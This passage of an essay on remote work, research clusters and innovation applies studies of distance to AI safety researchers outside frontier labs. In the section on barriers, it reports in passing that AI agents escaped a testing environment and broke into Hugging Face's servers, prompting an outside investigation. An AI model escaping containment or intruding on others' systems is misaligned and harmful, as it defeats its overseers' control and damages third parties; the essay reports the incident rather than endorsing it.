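In *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2024) examined ideas directly, using records from HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT services company. Employees there submit suggestions through an online system, alone or with up to four colleagues. A supervisor reviews each idea first, followed by a panel of executives and sometimes the client who would benefit from it. This process stayed the same while the company moved from office work to working from home and then to hybrid work.

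Gibbs and colleagues studied more than 48,000 employees, comparing each person with themselves across the three periods and adjusting for the time of year and a long-term trend. When everyone worked from home, people submitted ideas at about the same rate as in the office. In the hybrid period, the average fell 22%, from 0.009 ideas per employee per month to 0.007. Ideas were rare even in the office, where the average employee would have taken about nine years to submit one.

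The adjusted estimate is a fall of 0.006 ideas a month, about two thirds of the office average. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on what we assume would have happened without hybrid work. We can be more confident that there was a fall, because Gibbs and colleagues also found one when they allowed for a curved trend or a delay between having an idea and submitting it.

The evidence that ideas got worse when people worked from home is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main analysis, the chance that a client rated an idea highly fell by 18 percentage points, from 64% in the office, and the chance that the company shared an idea with the client fell by 9 points. The chance that the company accepted an idea fell by 7 points, but this drop was not statistically significant. These estimates include only months in which reviewers had dealt with at least half of the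 ideas. With other cut-offs, most of the estimates were no longer statistically significant, and Gibbs and colleagues concluded only that working from home did not improve quality. Hybrid work had no significant effect on quality.

Gibbs and colleagues suggest that coordination problems explain why mixing office and home work was worse than working entirely in either place. When everyone is at home, they all use the same chat rooms and video calls, but in hybrid work some people talk in the corridor while others wait online. Office swipe-card records support this, since the number of ideas fell further in teams whose members differed more in how often they came in.

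Coordination can't be the whole explanation, because ideas also became rarer in teams whose members all had the same pattern. Most of these teams were still fully remote, working much as they had during the lockdown, when the number of ideas had held up. Perhaps they had stopped making an effort to stay in touch, or missed contact with other teams. But something unrelated to remote work could also have changed by then. The whole company switched at the same time, so no group stayed in the office for comparison, and Gibbs and colleagues advise caution about cause and effect.

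The suggestions were also very different from scientific breakthroughs. Many were ideas for cutting costs or improving a process, and innovation was not a core part of these employees' jobs.

### Feedback to junior engineers

The best evidence on training comes from software engineers at a large American online retailer. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied the comments that engineers make on each other's code before it goes live. These reviews are partly quality control and partly teaching, since the reviewer usually has more experience at the company than the code's author.

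Before the pandemic, some teams of engineers sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Which kind of team an engineer was on often depended on whether there was a free desk near their teammates. When the offices closed, both kinds of team started working from home, but only the first lost the benefit of sitting together. Unlike the Microsoft study, this study compares two groups of office workers who went remote at the same time.

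While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams received 24% more comments than those on split teams. Once everyone was at home, the difference shrank to 7%. By comparing each engineer before and after the offices closed, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity reduced feedback by about 1.5 comments per piece of code, or 18%. The lost comments came entirely from teammates, not from people on other teams, which makes it unlikely that the single-building teams had simply been doing work that needed more discussion.

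People also asked fewer follow-up questions when they were apart, so being together seems to have increased online communication rather than replacing it with conversations at the desk. Young engineers and those new to the company lost the most feedback. Women also lost more than men, and they asked fewer colleagues for comments once they couldn't do so in person.

Working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart. This fits the Allen curve and means two people at opposite ends of a campus may gain little from being in the same city. Having one distant teammate also affected colleagues who sat near each other. Teams usually held a meeting entirely by video if one member couldn't be in the room, and two engineers in the same building exchanged about 15% fewer comments when a teammate was in the other building. Feedback between existing teammates also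 fell after a new hire split a single-building team across the two buildings, though only 16 teams went through this change and the estimate is imprecise.

To find out whether feedback improved the code, Emanuel and colleagues looked at what happened when the company later told staff to come in three days a week. Engineers whose teammates were all in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on more scattered teams. This is a large improvement, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of programs, and it is surprising given how little extra time people spent together. On a typical weekday, an engineer on a same-city team was in the office with 27% of their teammates, compared with 13% for the others. Days when the whole team came in may explain some of the improvement, since 58% of same-city teams had at least one a month and almost none of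 the others did.

The benefits of sitting together also seemed to last. During the closures, engineers who had sat with their team were about 3 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than similar engineers who had not, as we would expect if they had learned more. However, the company's code quality records begin after the offices closed, so we can't check whether these engineers were already better.

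Training junior colleagues reduced senior engineers' own output. Before the closures, senior engineers who sat with their teams completed 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, in a company where the average engineer completed about two. The difference disappeared when everyone went home. In a study that measured only output over a few months, remote work could therefore appear to make people more productive, although junior staff were learning less. The company also hired fewer young engineers while it was remote, with the share of new engineers under 29 falling from more than half to less than a third.

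Research groups face a similar trade-off if teaching students takes senior scientists' time away from their own papers. The loss of feedback may also explain Lin and colleagues' finding that little-known researchers do less conceptual work in remote teams. Reviewing code is only loosely similar to planning an experiment, though, and most members of a remote scientific team have local colleagues who can teach them.

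### A randomised trial of hybrid work

Hybrid work did not harm performance in the only one of these studies that randomly assigned it. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, from August 2021 to January 2022. The 1,612 participants were graduates working in engineering, marketing and finance. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others had to come in every day. Shanghai had very few COVID cases at the time, so office life was close to normal.

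During the trial, 4.8% of the hybrid group left the company, compared with 7.2% of the office group. Bloom and colleagues then followed performance reviews for two years. The groups' average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, never differed by more than 0.06, and the confidence intervals exclude a difference of more than about 0.15. The researchers could also rule out a 10% change in lines of code written by the 653 computer engineers. They found no difference in promotions, but that evidence was less precise.

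Some reviews included a separate score for innovation, and these scores also showed no sign of harm. Bloom and colleagues identified them by searching the review forms for keywords such as "R&D". A manager's rating of someone's work on such tasks is useful, but it's unlikely to show whether the company missed one or two exceptional ideas.

The difference between the groups was also smaller than the policy allowed. Volunteers in the hybrid group worked from home on about 55% of the days when they were allowed to, and the rest of the group on about 40%. For most people, this meant one day a week, usually Friday. Trip.com excluded interns and new staff on probation because it thought on-site learning was especially important for them. Emanuel and colleagues found the largest losses among such employees, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

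The trial may also have missed harm that whole teams shared. Because the company assigned people by birthday, colleagues on the same team often ended up in different groups. If one person stayed at home on Friday and the team moved its meeting online, the people in the office would have had a worse meeting too. Both groups would then do equally badly, and the comparison would show no effect. This concern is realistic because colleagues' locations mattered so much at Microsoft and at the online retailer. Bloom and colleagues found that people did no worse when their manager was in the hybrid group, which is some reassurance.

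Trip.com and HCL had different results, but they also had different office schedules. At Trip.com everyone was in the office on the same three days, whereas HCL's staff chose their own days. If hybrid work is harmful because of poor coordination, fixed office days may avoid most of the problem. Bloom and colleagues were unsure whether their results would extend to people who come in one day a week or less, so the trial provides little evidence about collaborators in different cities.

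### Scientific papers since 2020

The largest study of science in this section is *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, by Sara Venturini and colleagues. It examined 1.6 million papers posted between 2000 and 2023 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before or alongside journal publication. Posting dates are a better guide to when people did the work than journal dates, which can be much later. About half of the papers were in physics, and most of the rest were in computer science and mathematics.

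The share of collaborations that crossed institutions rose until 2015, fell until 2021 and then rose again. The average distance between co-authors grew throughout, but much faster after 2021. Papers unrelated to COVID followed the same pattern, so a rush of international research on the virus can't explain it.

Venturini and colleagues also estimated how strongly distance discouraged collaboration. In their model, the chance that a paper joins two particular institutions is proportional to

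√(s₁ × s₂) / (d + 100)^α

where s₁ and s₂ measure how much each institution collaborates, d is the distance between them in kilometres, and α is the strength of the effect of distance. Suppose one pair of equally active institutions is 100 km apart and another is 900 km apart. If α is 1, the closer pair is five times as likely to collaborate. If α is 0.5, it's only about 2.2 times as likely. The estimated α was fairly steady until about 2018, rose sharply until 2021 and fell until the end of 2023.

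The pandemic may explain the change in 2021, since researchers had become used to video calls and a project that began in 2020 might take a year to produce a paper. But collaboration between institutions had been declining since 2015, and distance had been mattering more since about 2018. We don't know what caused these trends, so we can't be sure that the pandemic ended them. The decline also overlaps with the years in which Chen and colleagues found that remote teams did best. Perhaps researchers were dropping their weaker distant partnerships, which would make the remaining ones look better.

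First-year citations to papers unrelated to COVID rose slowly from 2008, then fell after 2020. Venturini and colleagues suggest that research suffered because scientists had fewer spontaneous conversations in person. That is possible, but closed laboratories, illness, childcare and cancelled conferences could also have made papers worse or less widely known. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because the pandemic affected almost every researcher at once and left no comparison group that kept working as before.

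The growth in distant collaboration has probably had too little effect to explain a noticeable fall in average citations. Chen and colleagues found that teams received about 6% fewer citations after becoming remote. At that rate, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of papers by remote teams would lower average citations by only about 0.6%.

The effect could be larger if lockdown harmed everyone's work, including that of on-site teams. In 2020, two colleagues in one department still had the same affiliation but were talking by video from their homes. We could test this by comparing on-site teams, which lost daily contact when their campuses closed, with teams that were already spread across cities. If losing contact caused the decline, citations to the on-site teams' papers should have fallen further. Venturini and colleagues plotted citations against distance for several periods but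 did not report this comparison.

Citation habits may have changed as well. The number of papers in the sample rose from about 96,000 a year in 2015–2019 to about 147,000 a year in 2021–2023. Suppose 100,000 new papers receive 300,000 citations in their first year, an average of 3 each. If the number of papers grows to 150,000 but their citations grow only to 420,000, the average falls to 2.8. This could happen even if the papers are as good as before, because researchers don't have time to keep up with everything new. Scientists who switched to studying COVID would also have stopped citing new work in their old fields for a while.

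The most recent figures may also be too low. Venturini and colleagues used a December 2024 copy of the citation database, and databases take time to record new citations, so some citations to papers from late 2023 were probably still missing.

First-year citations are a poor measure of breakthroughs, since an unfamiliar idea may take years to catch on. They also don't show whether research became more or less original. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2022), whom Venturini and colleagues cite, found that the pandemic stimulated novel research. Some of that novelty presumably came from scientists moving to an unfamiliar and urgent problem, so the finding isn't good evidence that remote work helps people have new ideas.

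### Patents since 2020

Davison's *When Working From Home Matters* avoids some of these problems by comparing different offices of the same American company. After the pandemic began, people went to the office more in counties with high support for Donald Trump. Davison used these local political attitudes as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much people work from home but should not otherwise affect how much they invent.

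Working from home more had no significant effect on patenting overall, but it reduced patenting in companies that were large, highly innovative or in rapidly changing areas of technology. This would fit Lin and colleagues' view that distance does most harm when ideas are new and vague, since people in fast-moving fields have less established knowledge to rely on. However, these findings depend on the assumption that political attitudes affected patents only through office attendance. Counties that voted differently also tended to differ in how long they closed schools and businesses, and these closures could have affected inventors too. The negative results are also less secure than the overall finding because they come from particular groups of companies.

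Remote work also seems to have changed what people invented. Yoon's *The Direction of Innovation and Work from Home* found that companies that adopted home working applied for more patents on technology for remote communication. Smaller and younger companies accounted for most of the increase. NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Innovation in Remote Work Technologies* (2026) summarises a study of US patent applications, which found that the share for technology that supports working from home rose by about two thirds within three years of the start of the pandemic and was still about 50% higher after five years. Much of this increase was in video conferencing, speech recognition and audio processing.

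These patent applications are still less than 1% of the total, and an application doesn't mean anyone will use the invention. But the tools people relied on in 2020 may be a poor guide to what remote teams can do later. Better sound and video should make calls less tiring and easier to follow. They would do less for a junior researcher who hesitates to ask a distant colleague for help, or for two people who would only have met in a corridor.

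## What the evidence predicts for AI safety researchers away from the labs

None of the studies so far followed AI safety researchers, so applying them to the field involves a good deal of inference. Outside safety researchers, meaning those who don't work for a frontier lab, may live in Nairobi or a few streets from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Even those in San Francisco can't walk in and look at the results of last night's training run, so moving closer to the labs would remove only part of what separates outsiders from them.

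### Four barriers

A safety researcher outside the labs may be far from their co-authors, from clusters of other safety researchers, or from both. A researcher in London, for example, lives near many others in the field but may be 8,600 km from a co-author in San Francisco.

Confidentiality is a barrier to collaboration at any distance. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports both sides' accounts. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after some of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment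 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but has not said exactly what the researchers did wrong.

We don't know which account is right. Either way, people at the labs now have more reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders, and living nearby won't change that. METR is based in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI, and had permission to investigate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a milder case, in which METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw the evidence, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative, so other outsiders can't check it.

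Access to models and computing power is a separate problem, because a lab could tell an outsider everything it knows and still not let them run an experiment on an unreleased model. Outsiders also have much less computing power. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices the company charges customers. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, offered its summer 2026 fellows a computing budget of $12,000 for 12 weeks, which would last five days at OpenAI's rate.

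Researchers who work closely with lab staff do not necessarily get access to the lab's internal models. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers mentor people from outside the company, with shared workspaces in Berkeley and London. Yet the fellows mainly use open-source models and public services, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page. More than 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers, so people can do publishable safety research without internal models. But they may be unable to study questions that depend on those models, such as whether a new training method makes an unreleased system less honest.

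### Five predictions

**Experienced researchers who already work well together should lose only a little by living in different cities.** Lin and colleagues found a loss of about 4% after all controls. Chen and colleagues found a loss of 4% to 6% when they compared teams with themselves, though it seemed to have disappeared by the 2010s. Their estimate for computer science, mathematics and engineering was 1.1 percentage points, which is a loss of about 11% if teams in those fields produce disruptive work at the average rate. A reasonable range for AI safety is therefore no loss to about 11%. This range could be wrong because Lin and colleagues left out conference papers and both studies rely on the disruption index.

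**In joint projects with lab staff, outsiders will probably do relatively more of the work of carrying out the research and less of conceiving it.** Lin and colleagues found that, after controls, the same scientist was about 5 percentage points less likely to help conceive a paper when working remotely. But the pattern could reverse if a project needs an unreleased model, because only the lab employee can run the experiments and the outsider may contribute mostly ideas and writing. Nobody seems to have tested this. The outsider's ideas may also be worse because the outsider doesn't know what the lab has already tried.

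**Newcomers will probably lose the most from working remotely.** Distance reduced joint conception most between famous and little-known co-authors (34% on-site, 23% remote), and young and recently hired engineers at the online retailer lost more of their feedback than the 18% average. These losses may not apply to a newcomer who sits near a good supervisor and works remotely only with other people.

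This prediction could matter for much of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics and found that only 22% of authors in its data had written more than one paper. Some of the rest are experienced people visiting from other fields, but many are probably beginners.

**Visits should recover much of the benefit of being together.** Pairs of distant chemists wrote about 66% more joint papers after cheap flights connected their cities. But this result only measures the number of papers, and the chemists could discuss whatever they liked. A safety researcher who flies to San Francisco may have a co-author who can't discuss the most relevant experiments. The Paris laboratories also produced fewer highly cited papers when they were separated, which is another reason to doubt that visits can fully replace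 being together.

**Living near a cluster should bring a modest gain at best.** Doubling the size of a cluster is associated with about 5% more patents per inventor, but Wiebe's corrections left little evidence that the cluster is the cause. These figures also come mostly from companies, whose secrets may have leaked more easily than a frontier lab's would. Outside researchers could learn more from each other, because independent safety organisations have fewer commercial secrets to protect and their staff can probably discuss their work more freely. If so, the number of outside researchers in a city would be a better guide to its value than the number of lab employees.

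### One team, three arrangements

Suppose three experienced safety researchers share an office in Vienna and have a fourth co-author at a lab in San Francisco, and that if all four worked in Vienna, they would have a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough each year. That figure is invented, and several others below are guesses, but we can use them to compare the sizes of the effects.

If the team stays fully remote, a penalty of up to 11% lowers the yearly chance to between 8.9% and 10%.

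Let's say visiting San Francisco twice a year removes half of the penalty for the Europeans. Each of them loses about three working days per trip to travel and jet lag, so two trips take 6 of roughly 220 working days, or 2.7%.

If they relocate, the penalty disappears. If the Bay Area has ten times as many safety researchers as Vienna, Moretti's elasticity implies a gain in output of about 16%, or zero if clusters don't cause the extra output. If visas, moving and settling in take each person three months, and they stay for four years, they lose about 6.3% of their working time.

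| Arrangement | Remote penalty | Gain from cluster | Working time lost | Yearly chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully remote | 0–11% | None | None | 8.9–10.0% |
| Two visits a year | 0–5.5% | None | 2.7% | 9.2–9.7% |
| Relocation for four years | None | 0–16% | 6.3% | 9.4–10.9% |

The ranges overlap too much for the evidence on distance to settle the choice. On these assumptions, visits make up for the time they take only if the remote penalty is more than about 5%, which is near the middle of the range. This leaves out the chance for the team to meet other people and start projects that would not otherwise exist, which may be the main benefit of visits. The lab employee could instead fly to Vienna, which would take one person's time rather than three people's, but then the Europeans would not meet anyone new in San Francisco.

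The figures for relocation are probably too favourable, because the table assumes that moving to San Francisco removes the whole remote penalty. The co-author would still work in an office that the others can't freely enter. At the online retailer, even a ten-minute walk between teammates reduced feedback, so the team would gain much more from sitting together than from living in the same city. Some lab employees may be willing to spend a day a week in an outside office, so the team should ask the co-author about this before signing a lease.

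Relocation could also separate the collaborators it is meant to bring together. If one of the three can't get a visa, the other two have to choose between leaving a colleague behind and staying. According to a MATS retrospective, non-citizens can typically visit the US for up to three months, while people can get a visa to do independent research in London for up to six months. Moving to London would put the Viennese in a larger cluster but still leave them an ocean away from their co-author.

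Moving is more likely to be worth it for a newcomer. Someone who is learning alone, with nobody nearby to look at their code or tell them that an idea is hopeless, has the most to gain. Even a few months might be enough to learn the basics and find people to work with later. But if one of the three in Vienna is just starting out, they already have two experienced colleagues in the same room, and leaving them could do more harm than good.

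None of the three arrangements lets the team see confidential results or use unreleased models. If the project needs either, negotiating an access agreement is likely to help more than travel.

### In-person and remote training programmes

Programmes that train safety researchers have tried in-person, remote and mixed formats, but they don't seem to have compared them properly.

MATS holds its main phase mostly in Berkeley, with some fellows in London. For autumn 2026, it said it preferred people to attend in person but was open to remote participation. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, fellows typically choose London to be with their mentor or because they prefer to work from the UK. The organisers pay for housing and travel, so they presumably think that bringing people together is worth the money. Their opinion deserves some weight because they have watched hundreds of fellows, but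 they haven't published a test of it.

After the main phase, many fellows continue their projects in an extension phase. Of the 36 participants in the spring 2024 extension, about 45% worked from an office in London, 11% from one in Berkeley, and 45% remotely, mainly because of visas or for personal reasons. Participants described the main phase as a "melting pot of ideas", in which they learned about the field and began their projects, and the extension as the time when they finished experiments and wrote papers. MATS therefore brings people together while they choose projects, and lets many of them work remotely afterwards. This is close to what Lin and colleagues would recommend, though nothing suggests that MATS designed it with their study in mind.

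About three quarters of the extension participants published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS did not report this separately for remote and office workers, and 36 people would be too few to learn much from anyway. If 17 of the 20 office workers and 10 of the 16 remote ones had published, the gap between 85% and 63% could plausibly be due to chance. A difference of a few per cent in the rate of breakthroughs would be impossible to detect.

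The retrospective contains some evidence about how hard it is to find collaborators. One group of new participants extended an earlier participant's research without at first knowing about that person or being in contact with them, and MATS regretted not having introduced them. Participants also asked for more help meeting people while they were remote, and MATS planned to integrate them better. Someone who knows what both sides are working on could fix the first problem with an email introduction, even from a different city.

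Working in a hub for a few months did not quickly lead to jobs at the labs. In a survey answered mostly by London participants, joining an existing safety organisation was a common goal, and many hoped to join a frontier lab. Five months after the programme, MATS knew of no clear case in which someone who had planned to join a frontier lab had done so. The follow-up had only 18 responses, and the labs have grown since, but the result is a useful warning to anyone who plans to move mainly in the hope of being hired.

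In a later survey, MATS asked alumni how the fellowship had helped them. Of the 123 who responded, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Of these benefits, connections most obviously depend on meeting people in person. A well-known programme can also strengthen the CV of someone who takes part remotely, and a mentor can write a reference for someone they have supervised by video, though perhaps with less confidence. Those who responded were probably more successful than average, and they can't know how they would have done without MATS.

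Remote programmes are cheaper and can reach more people. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs beginners with mentors for three months, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a remote course in which about half of the participants studied part-time. Its organisers thought that requiring full-time attendance would have meant missing some very talented people. A small loss per person can easily be worth accepting if most would otherwise never take part.

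People who have taken part in remote training disagree about how much they missed. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* describes interviews with participants in another low-cost programme, who cared surprisingly little whether it was remote. They tended to think they would prefer the remote version, but had not tried both. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* who had done both the camp and MATS learned a lot from the camp but found MATS more useful. MATS was full-time as well as in person, so we can't tell whether meeting in person made the difference.

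Some restrictions on where researchers can work are legal, so better video calls would not remove them. Anthropic accepts remote fellows in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada if they have permission to work there. Someone with permission to work in Canada could therefore join from Vancouver, more than 1,200 km from the Berkeley workspace, but nobody could join from Paris, about 340 km from the London workspace.

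### Arguments about moving to a hub

Among the MATS participants, people from outside the United States made the strongest case for moving. Some said there were few opportunities outside the Bay Area, and others said they had no local research community, for example in India. For them, the alternative to moving may be working alone, a much worse situation than that of most remote scientists in the large studies. The remote researchers Lin and colleagues studied generally had a university department around them. The published penalties for remote collaboration could therefore understate what an isolated safety researcher loses.

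London offers much of what these researchers lack. MATS describes its office there, the London Initiative for Safe AI, as part of the largest AI safety hub outside the Bay Area. The office hosts weekly talks by researchers from several organisations. In 2024, MATS also arranged for participants to present their projects to safety researchers at Google DeepMind's London offices.

However, some participants who could legally have worked in Berkeley preferred to stay elsewhere in the United States. They gave only personal preference as a reason, but people who are happier where they are may also work better there. People who join an office also don't always use it. Of those who joined the London office, 58% worked there regularly and 25% came less often. The other 17% came rarely or never, so they paid London rents while working much as they could have at home.

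Independent research is also insecure. Five months after the programme, a third of the participants were doing independent research, and 3 of the 18 people in the follow-up were unemployed. A grant that pays for a year in a cheap city might last six months in San Francisco. If the researcher needs a year to get a result, the extra six months matter far more than the difference of a few per cent between on-site and remote teams. This doesn't apply to someone whose employer or fellowship covers the higher costs.

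### How often outsiders write papers with lab staff

If distance, confidentiality and limited access all discourage joint work, lab employees and outsiders should write few papers together. Researchers have found few such joint papers, at least between academics and industry as a whole.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) measured what share of AI preprints (papers posted online before or instead of journal publication) had both academic and industry authors. It compared that share with the share expected if authors picked each other at random. For example, if 30% of authors worked in industry and every paper had two authors, random choice would make 42% of teams mixed (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The real share was far below the random one in every subfield examined, and mixed teams had not increased comparably as AI research grew.

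This is weaker evidence of a barrier than it sounds. People in every field tend to write papers with nearby colleagues, so random choice is an unrealistic comparison. The study also could not identify authors' employers for some papers that turned out to be mixed. Nor does the comparison show why people stay apart. To separate the effect of distance from that of confidentiality, we would have to check whether academics near a lab write more papers with its staff than equally qualified academics elsewhere.

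*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities in research on generative AI, although experts often moved between the two. Companies published fewer papers but dominated the citations in work on safety and reliability. Someone who leaves a lab for a university takes years of know-how with them, even if they can't discuss particular projects. Agrawal and colleagues found that inventors' old colleagues kept citing them after they moved away. By analogy, a former lab employee may be an outside team's best link to current practice. An outsider could stay at home and still benefit from hiring such a person.

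Company papers are heavily cited, perhaps because lab staff are better researchers, have better models to study, or are more famous. If they are better researchers, outsiders should try to work with them. If they are only more famous, a joint paper would bring outsiders more attention but not necessarily better ideas.

### A field of preprints and conference papers

AI researchers usually publish their work as preprints and conference papers, often with code. An outsider in Vienna can read a paper and start changing its code on the day it appears. Distance should matter less than in a field where people must build their own lasers, because more of the knowledge is written down.

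But much know-how is left out of the papers. MATS participants mostly had no trouble with basic programming, but they struggled with research methods and the details of machine learning. They often had to learn by trial and error, and wanted advice on how to store experimental results and how to train language models with reinforcement learning. Collins's capacitor is an older example of the same kind of knowledge. Someone who has trained many models knows that a particular kind of failure usually means a bug in the scoring code, and would notice it on a colleague's screen in seconds.

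Openness helps outsiders keep up with academics and each other, but not with what the labs keep secret. When labs described their best models in detail, a reader far away was only slightly behind an employee. The more the labs withhold, the further behind that reader falls, and the more valuable legitimate contact with lab staff becomes.

We also can't assume that the excluded conference papers would look like the journal articles. Conference deadlines often force teams to finish a project in months, which may be harder for remote teams that communicate slowly. But conferences also bring the field together several times a year, giving distant co-authors regular chances to meet. We can't tell from the evidence which of these matters more.

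### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the technical work that remote collaborators used to do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October, its agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the agents may not have improved quite as much as the figures suggest.

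Coming up with research ideas has changed less. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had intervened at least once.

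Proximity could become more valuable if AI agents do the experiments, because people would then spend more of their time on the vague early stage that Lin and colleagues think suffers most from distance. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 for working out the idea and 80 for everything else, and working remotely adds 5 days to the first part. In a year of 250 working days, an on-site team finishes 2.5 projects and a remote team about 2.4. If agents cut the 80 days to 20, the on-site team finishes 6.25 projects a year and the remote team about 5.6. The gap between them grows from about 0.1 projects a year to about 0.7.

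Newcomers might be hit especially hard. Performing experiments was the only role that scientists were no less likely to take on in remote teams, and junior people have often earned a place on a project by doing it. If an AI agent can do the same work by the next morning, a senior researcher has less reason to involve a distant beginner. This is an inference from two separate findings, and no one has measured whether it is happening.

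There is also a good case that agents make proximity less valuable, because much of the help people get from colleagues is technical and agents can increasingly provide it. At OpenAI, several teams held sessions to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined. A beginner in Vienna who can get an instant answer from an agent loses less by not having a colleague at the next desk to ask.

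But the OpenAI evidence comes from people who already worked among experts and may have learned from them what to ask. Their agents can also work directly with the company's own systems. A beginner with the same agent but no colleagues may accept a plausible bad answer, or get a good answer to the wrong question. Emanuel and colleagues found that people who sat together asked more follow-up questions online, so sitting with colleagues may help people use written advice as well as substitute for it.

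Agents also make small teams more self-sufficient. An outside group that once needed a lab partner to write and run its experiments may be able to do the whole project on public models. In the example above, access to agents matters much more than distance, because the remote team with agents finishes more than twice as many projects as the on-site team without them. OpenAI staff seem to value access highly too. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Although the question was hypothetical and outsiders can buy capable agents from the same companies, few people would give up that much of their team to avoid a remote penalty of 4%.

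These arguments mostly depend on agents remaining better at execution than at having ideas, which may not last. OpenAI researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. If agents come to have most of the ideas too, researchers will depend less on the tacit knowledge that two people build up in a shared office and more on being able to afford good agents.

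For now, agents most likely reduce the value of being near people who can help with code and increase the value of being near people with good judgement about what to work on. Someone choosing where to live should therefore care more about who would discuss half-formed ideas with them than about how many engineers are in the city. Agents are also changing so quickly that what they could do in October 2026 isn't a reliable basis for deciding to move for five years.

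### Distance and independent judgement

Closeness to the labs could also be a disadvantage. Outsiders are useful partly because they can disagree with the labs, and people who spend a lot of time together tend to become more alike, as the neighbouring laboratories in Paris did. If safety researchers near the labs come to share the labs' view of which risks are serious, the field could miss risks that both groups overlook.

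Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) shared some of this concern. Several questioned the rigour or neutrality of company research, and one objected to the assumption that the labs must know what they're talking about because they have the best scientists. But the paper acknowledges that companies have talented researchers and data on how large numbers of people use their products. Researchers who avoid the labs entirely may stay independent but rely on outdated information.

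Distance from the labs doesn't make up for a lack of other kinds of independence, such as financial independence. A researcher in Vienna whose stipend comes from Anthropic has more reason to avoid offending Anthropic than a researcher in Berkeley with a five-year grant from a foundation. People who work inside a lab can also criticise it, as the letter from the three former OpenAI researchers shows. They risked their jobs, which outsiders don't, but they also knew things that an outsider could not have known. A field with people both inside and outside the labs is more likely to notice problems and to be able to talk about them.

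This suggests that some safety researchers should stay away from the hubs even if each would be slightly more productive there. Suppose ten teams in one city share an assumption that turns out to be false. All ten may waste a year, whereas an eleventh team elsewhere might have questioned the assumption. We have no estimate of how often this happens, so it isn't a strong reason for any one person to stay away. It is a better reason for funders to support more than one hub.

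### Is disruption the right goal?

Much valuable safety work doesn't displace earlier work, so the disruption index would undervalue it. If a team finds that a known test for deception no longer works on a new model, later papers will probably cite both the original test and the team's paper, which would give the team's paper a low score even if its result stops a company from relying on a broken test. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was useful because it established what had happened, not because it replaced an earlier theory.

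Remote teams may be well suited to checking published claims, because the work starts from a written document and the team can divide it clearly. They will likely have plenty to check, since AI produces results faster than people can examine them. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by its AI because of a sign error, a day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others. Outsiders can check public results from anywhere, and they are unlikely to be accused of having a stake in the answer.

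Disruptive research matters more if existing methods are not good enough. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI systems that fully automate their own improvement. If that requires a new approach rather than better versions of existing ones, losing even a few per cent of disruptive ideas could be serious. In that case, safety teams working on such ideas should meet in person when they can, though teams that audit deployed models have much less reason to do so.

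A safety idea also has to reach the people who build the models. A paper's disruption index is the same whether or not a lab adopts its method. Knowing someone at a lab could make adoption much more likely, because that person can explain why the method is worth trying and find out why an early version failed. The studies of distance did not measure this benefit, but it may give an outside team with a finished method a better reason to visit San Francisco than the hope of having a better idea there.
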